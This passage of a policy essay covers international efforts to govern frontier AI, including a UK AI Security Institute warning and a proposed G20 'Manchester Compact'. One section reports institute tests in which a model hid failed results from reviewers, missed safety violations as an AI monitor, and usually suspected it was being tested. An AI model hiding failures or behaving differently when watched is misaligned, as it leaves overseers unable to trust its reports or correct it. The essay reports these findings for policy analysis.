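- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

The last request was the most ambitious that so many governments had made together. However, Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the first signatories, and the word "explore" does not commit any government to building anything. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

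On 23 September, the heads of major AI companies went to the UN and asked for regulation (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Dario Amodei told the meeting that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

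A smaller group of countries then tried dealing with the companies directly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and a public collection of test results in a standard format. They also accepted oversight by national authorities and evaluation by independent third parties.

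The Paris signatories showed that a middle power can reach American companies without going through the American government. However, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign at first, and neither did any Chinese company. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and for Anthropic and OpenAI the most important of these authorities is in Washington.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

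Burnham's own plan followed a four-page warning from the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, they told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

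Their main concern was recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, reports that each OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents completed almost half of the multi-hour research tasks without human help.

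These figures measure how much work companies give to AI, not how much faster they progress. An agent can spend a week on an experiment that a good researcher would have skipped. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before because of this work, which is a better guide to progress.

The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why faster progress could be hard to supervise. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them. This rose to 51 percent when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, perhaps because that reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. Companies need AI reviewers because people can't read everything that agents produce. Anthropic's internal platform alone runs about 30,000 agents at the same time.

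In 85 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

De Zoete and Burnikell said they were highly uncertain whether AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The institute still argues for acting now, because a government that waited to be certain of faster progress would have little time left to respond.

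### The Manchester Compact

Burnham presented his plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails. Each could become a sentence that any government would sign or a duty that changed what companies do:

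| Burnham's guardrail | A version that is easy to sign | A version that would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Humans should remain in control | A developer stops if it cannot show that it controls a model |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Companies publish safety reports | Governments quickly share serious incidents, including those inside laboratories |
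| Independent experts check that developers manage the risks | Each country checks its own companies | Experts whom rival governments trust examine unreleased models |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays away from bad actors | Governments promote beneficial uses | Developers withhold models that would greatly help criminals |

If governments take the first guardrail literally, it conflicts with the institute's letter, because no frontier developer can promise that a model will act as intended if nobody knows how to ensure it. Governments could make the guardrail a condition for further development, and companies might then have to stop until researchers found a method. Burnham has not proposed that, and none of his guardrails limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it.

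Incident reporting is probably the easiest area in which to reach a concrete agreement. The leaders who signed the September call want it, and the United States and China have already agreed in principle to warn each other. The G20 could extend their channel to countries whose networks a runaway agent might enter. A government can report what happened on its networks without agreeing with others on how likely a catastrophe is.

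The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the following summit, in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

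Standards based on today's models could be out of date before leaders sign them. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Even at five months, such tasks would become more than five times as long between the letter and the November 2027 summit.

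Britain has also not yet put the guardrails into its own law. A parliamentary committee on human rights called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. The government answered on 20 November by emphasising the work of existing regulators, and Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a dedicated AI law. If Britain acted alone, it might drive investment elsewhere. But a British law would immediately apply to a leading laboratory, because Google DeepMind, although American-owned, has its headquarters in London. It would also show other governments what the guardrails meant in practice and that Britain was willing to risk losing investment for them.

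### What the G20 could accept

G20 ministers had taken a different approach on 2 September, under the US presidency. They issued a statement stressing national sovereignty, meaning each country's right to set its own AI policy. Under Burnham's plan, countries would accept common guardrails. The two approaches are compatible if each government puts the guardrails into its own law, but much less so if foreigners have to check that it has done so.

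US domestic policy is closer to Burnham's plan than Trump's rejection of global rules suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Members of Congress have drafted or introduced three bills that would set up federal testing and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

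Trump could therefore sign a text in which each country promises independent checks under its own laws, and present it as American policy that others had adopted. Such an agreement would be useful because it would spread testing to countries that lack it. But neither leader would learn from it what the other was training, since Chinese officials would have no reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company and answerable to Washington.

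Past agreements also suggest that a broad text is achievable. The G20 endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and both the United States and China signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Neither agreement stopped the two countries from racing to develop AI. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a government that objects to an obligation can usually get it reduced to an aspiration. Members can proceed without one another, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott, but a compact on frontier AI would have much less value without the United States, which leads the field.

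Support among the other members is also thinner than the number of recent declarations suggests. Only six of the 19 countries in the G20 were among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Counting Britain makes seven. India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia were absent, and Burnham would need most of them even for a coalition that left out the two leaders.

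Before the UN General Assembly in September, Burnham told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its AI expertise and its ties to the EU, the United States and China. He said he did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Few governments know as much about frontier models as Britain's. But China may doubt that Britain would be impartial, because Britain is a close American ally and made the same choice as Washington on the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

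### The comparison with 2008

Britain has led the G20 through an emergency before. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit became scarce around the world. G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington that November. Gordon Brown chaired the second in London in April 2009, where leaders promised $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, mostly through the International Monetary Fund, and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate bank regulation.

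The board is an attractive model for AI because it respects sovereignty. It has no power to impose rules. Its members agree on standards, put them into national law and review one another's progress, and a country with weak rules risks losing the trust of foreign investors. An AI version could start from the institute's standards.

When G20 leaders met in 2009, the financial crisis had already happened. Every government could see falling output and rising unemployment, so leaders did not have to persuade one another that the danger was real. AI has caused alarming incidents but nothing on that scale. Countries in 2009 also wanted the same outcome. China's huge spending programme helped exporters elsewhere, and no large economy hoped to gain a permanent lead from another's collapse. A country that slows its AI development may fear that a rival will gain such a lead.

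The leaders of 2008 also had institutions ready to use. Central banks could lend immediately, the International Monetary Fund already existed, and regulators had decades of experience with banks. In AI, a few private companies hold most of the expertise. The United States convened the first crisis summit, but its president now opposes global governance of AI.

Even with these advantages, the financial reforms were slow. Regulators agreed on the main new capital rules for banks in 2010 and gave banks until 2019 to phase them in. A similar timetable for AI would cover many generations of models.

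*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing would be too damaging. If so, the time before a crisis is best spent preparing proposals that leaders could adopt quickly. But a crisis would not guarantee cooperation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. An AI disaster might also leave leaders no time to hold a summit.

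### Acting before Washington and Beijing

The strongest argument for a coalition of middle powers is that it could change the incentive to race. The European Union already requires developers who sell the most powerful general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks, and can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. If Britain, Canada, Japan and others made similar demands, few companies would give up all those customers. The coalition also includes essential suppliers. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

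The two-state game in the first section shows how much pressure the coalition would need. Suppose both leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth 3.5 and holding back 3, so a penalty of just over 0.5 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Against a rival that is already racing, racing is worth 0.8 and holding back −1, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.8. Moderate pressure could therefore help the United States and China keep to an agreement, but it would not be enough to stop the race they are in now.

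Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain has a chance to lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part. A government's rules for AI sold in its market give it little control over a model that a foreign company uses only to build the next one. A coalition that sought more control by withholding chipmaking machines would harm its own companies and invite American retaliation.

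Middle powers, in turn, depend on American models to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals do. A government that barred those models, or angered the country that supplies them, could end up less safe. Each member of a coalition therefore has a reason to leave the hardest demands to someone else.

Middle powers don't need permission to prepare the means of verification. In 1976 Sweden persuaded governments negotiating in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists, who spent years working out how a worldwide network could detect secret nuclear tests. Their work became the basis of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Singapore, Canada or Norway could do the same for AI by developing tests and inspection methods that neither leading power would accept from the other.

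The Swedish precedent also supports the sceptics. It took 20 years to produce a treaty, which has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but never ratified it. Yet its monitoring network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.
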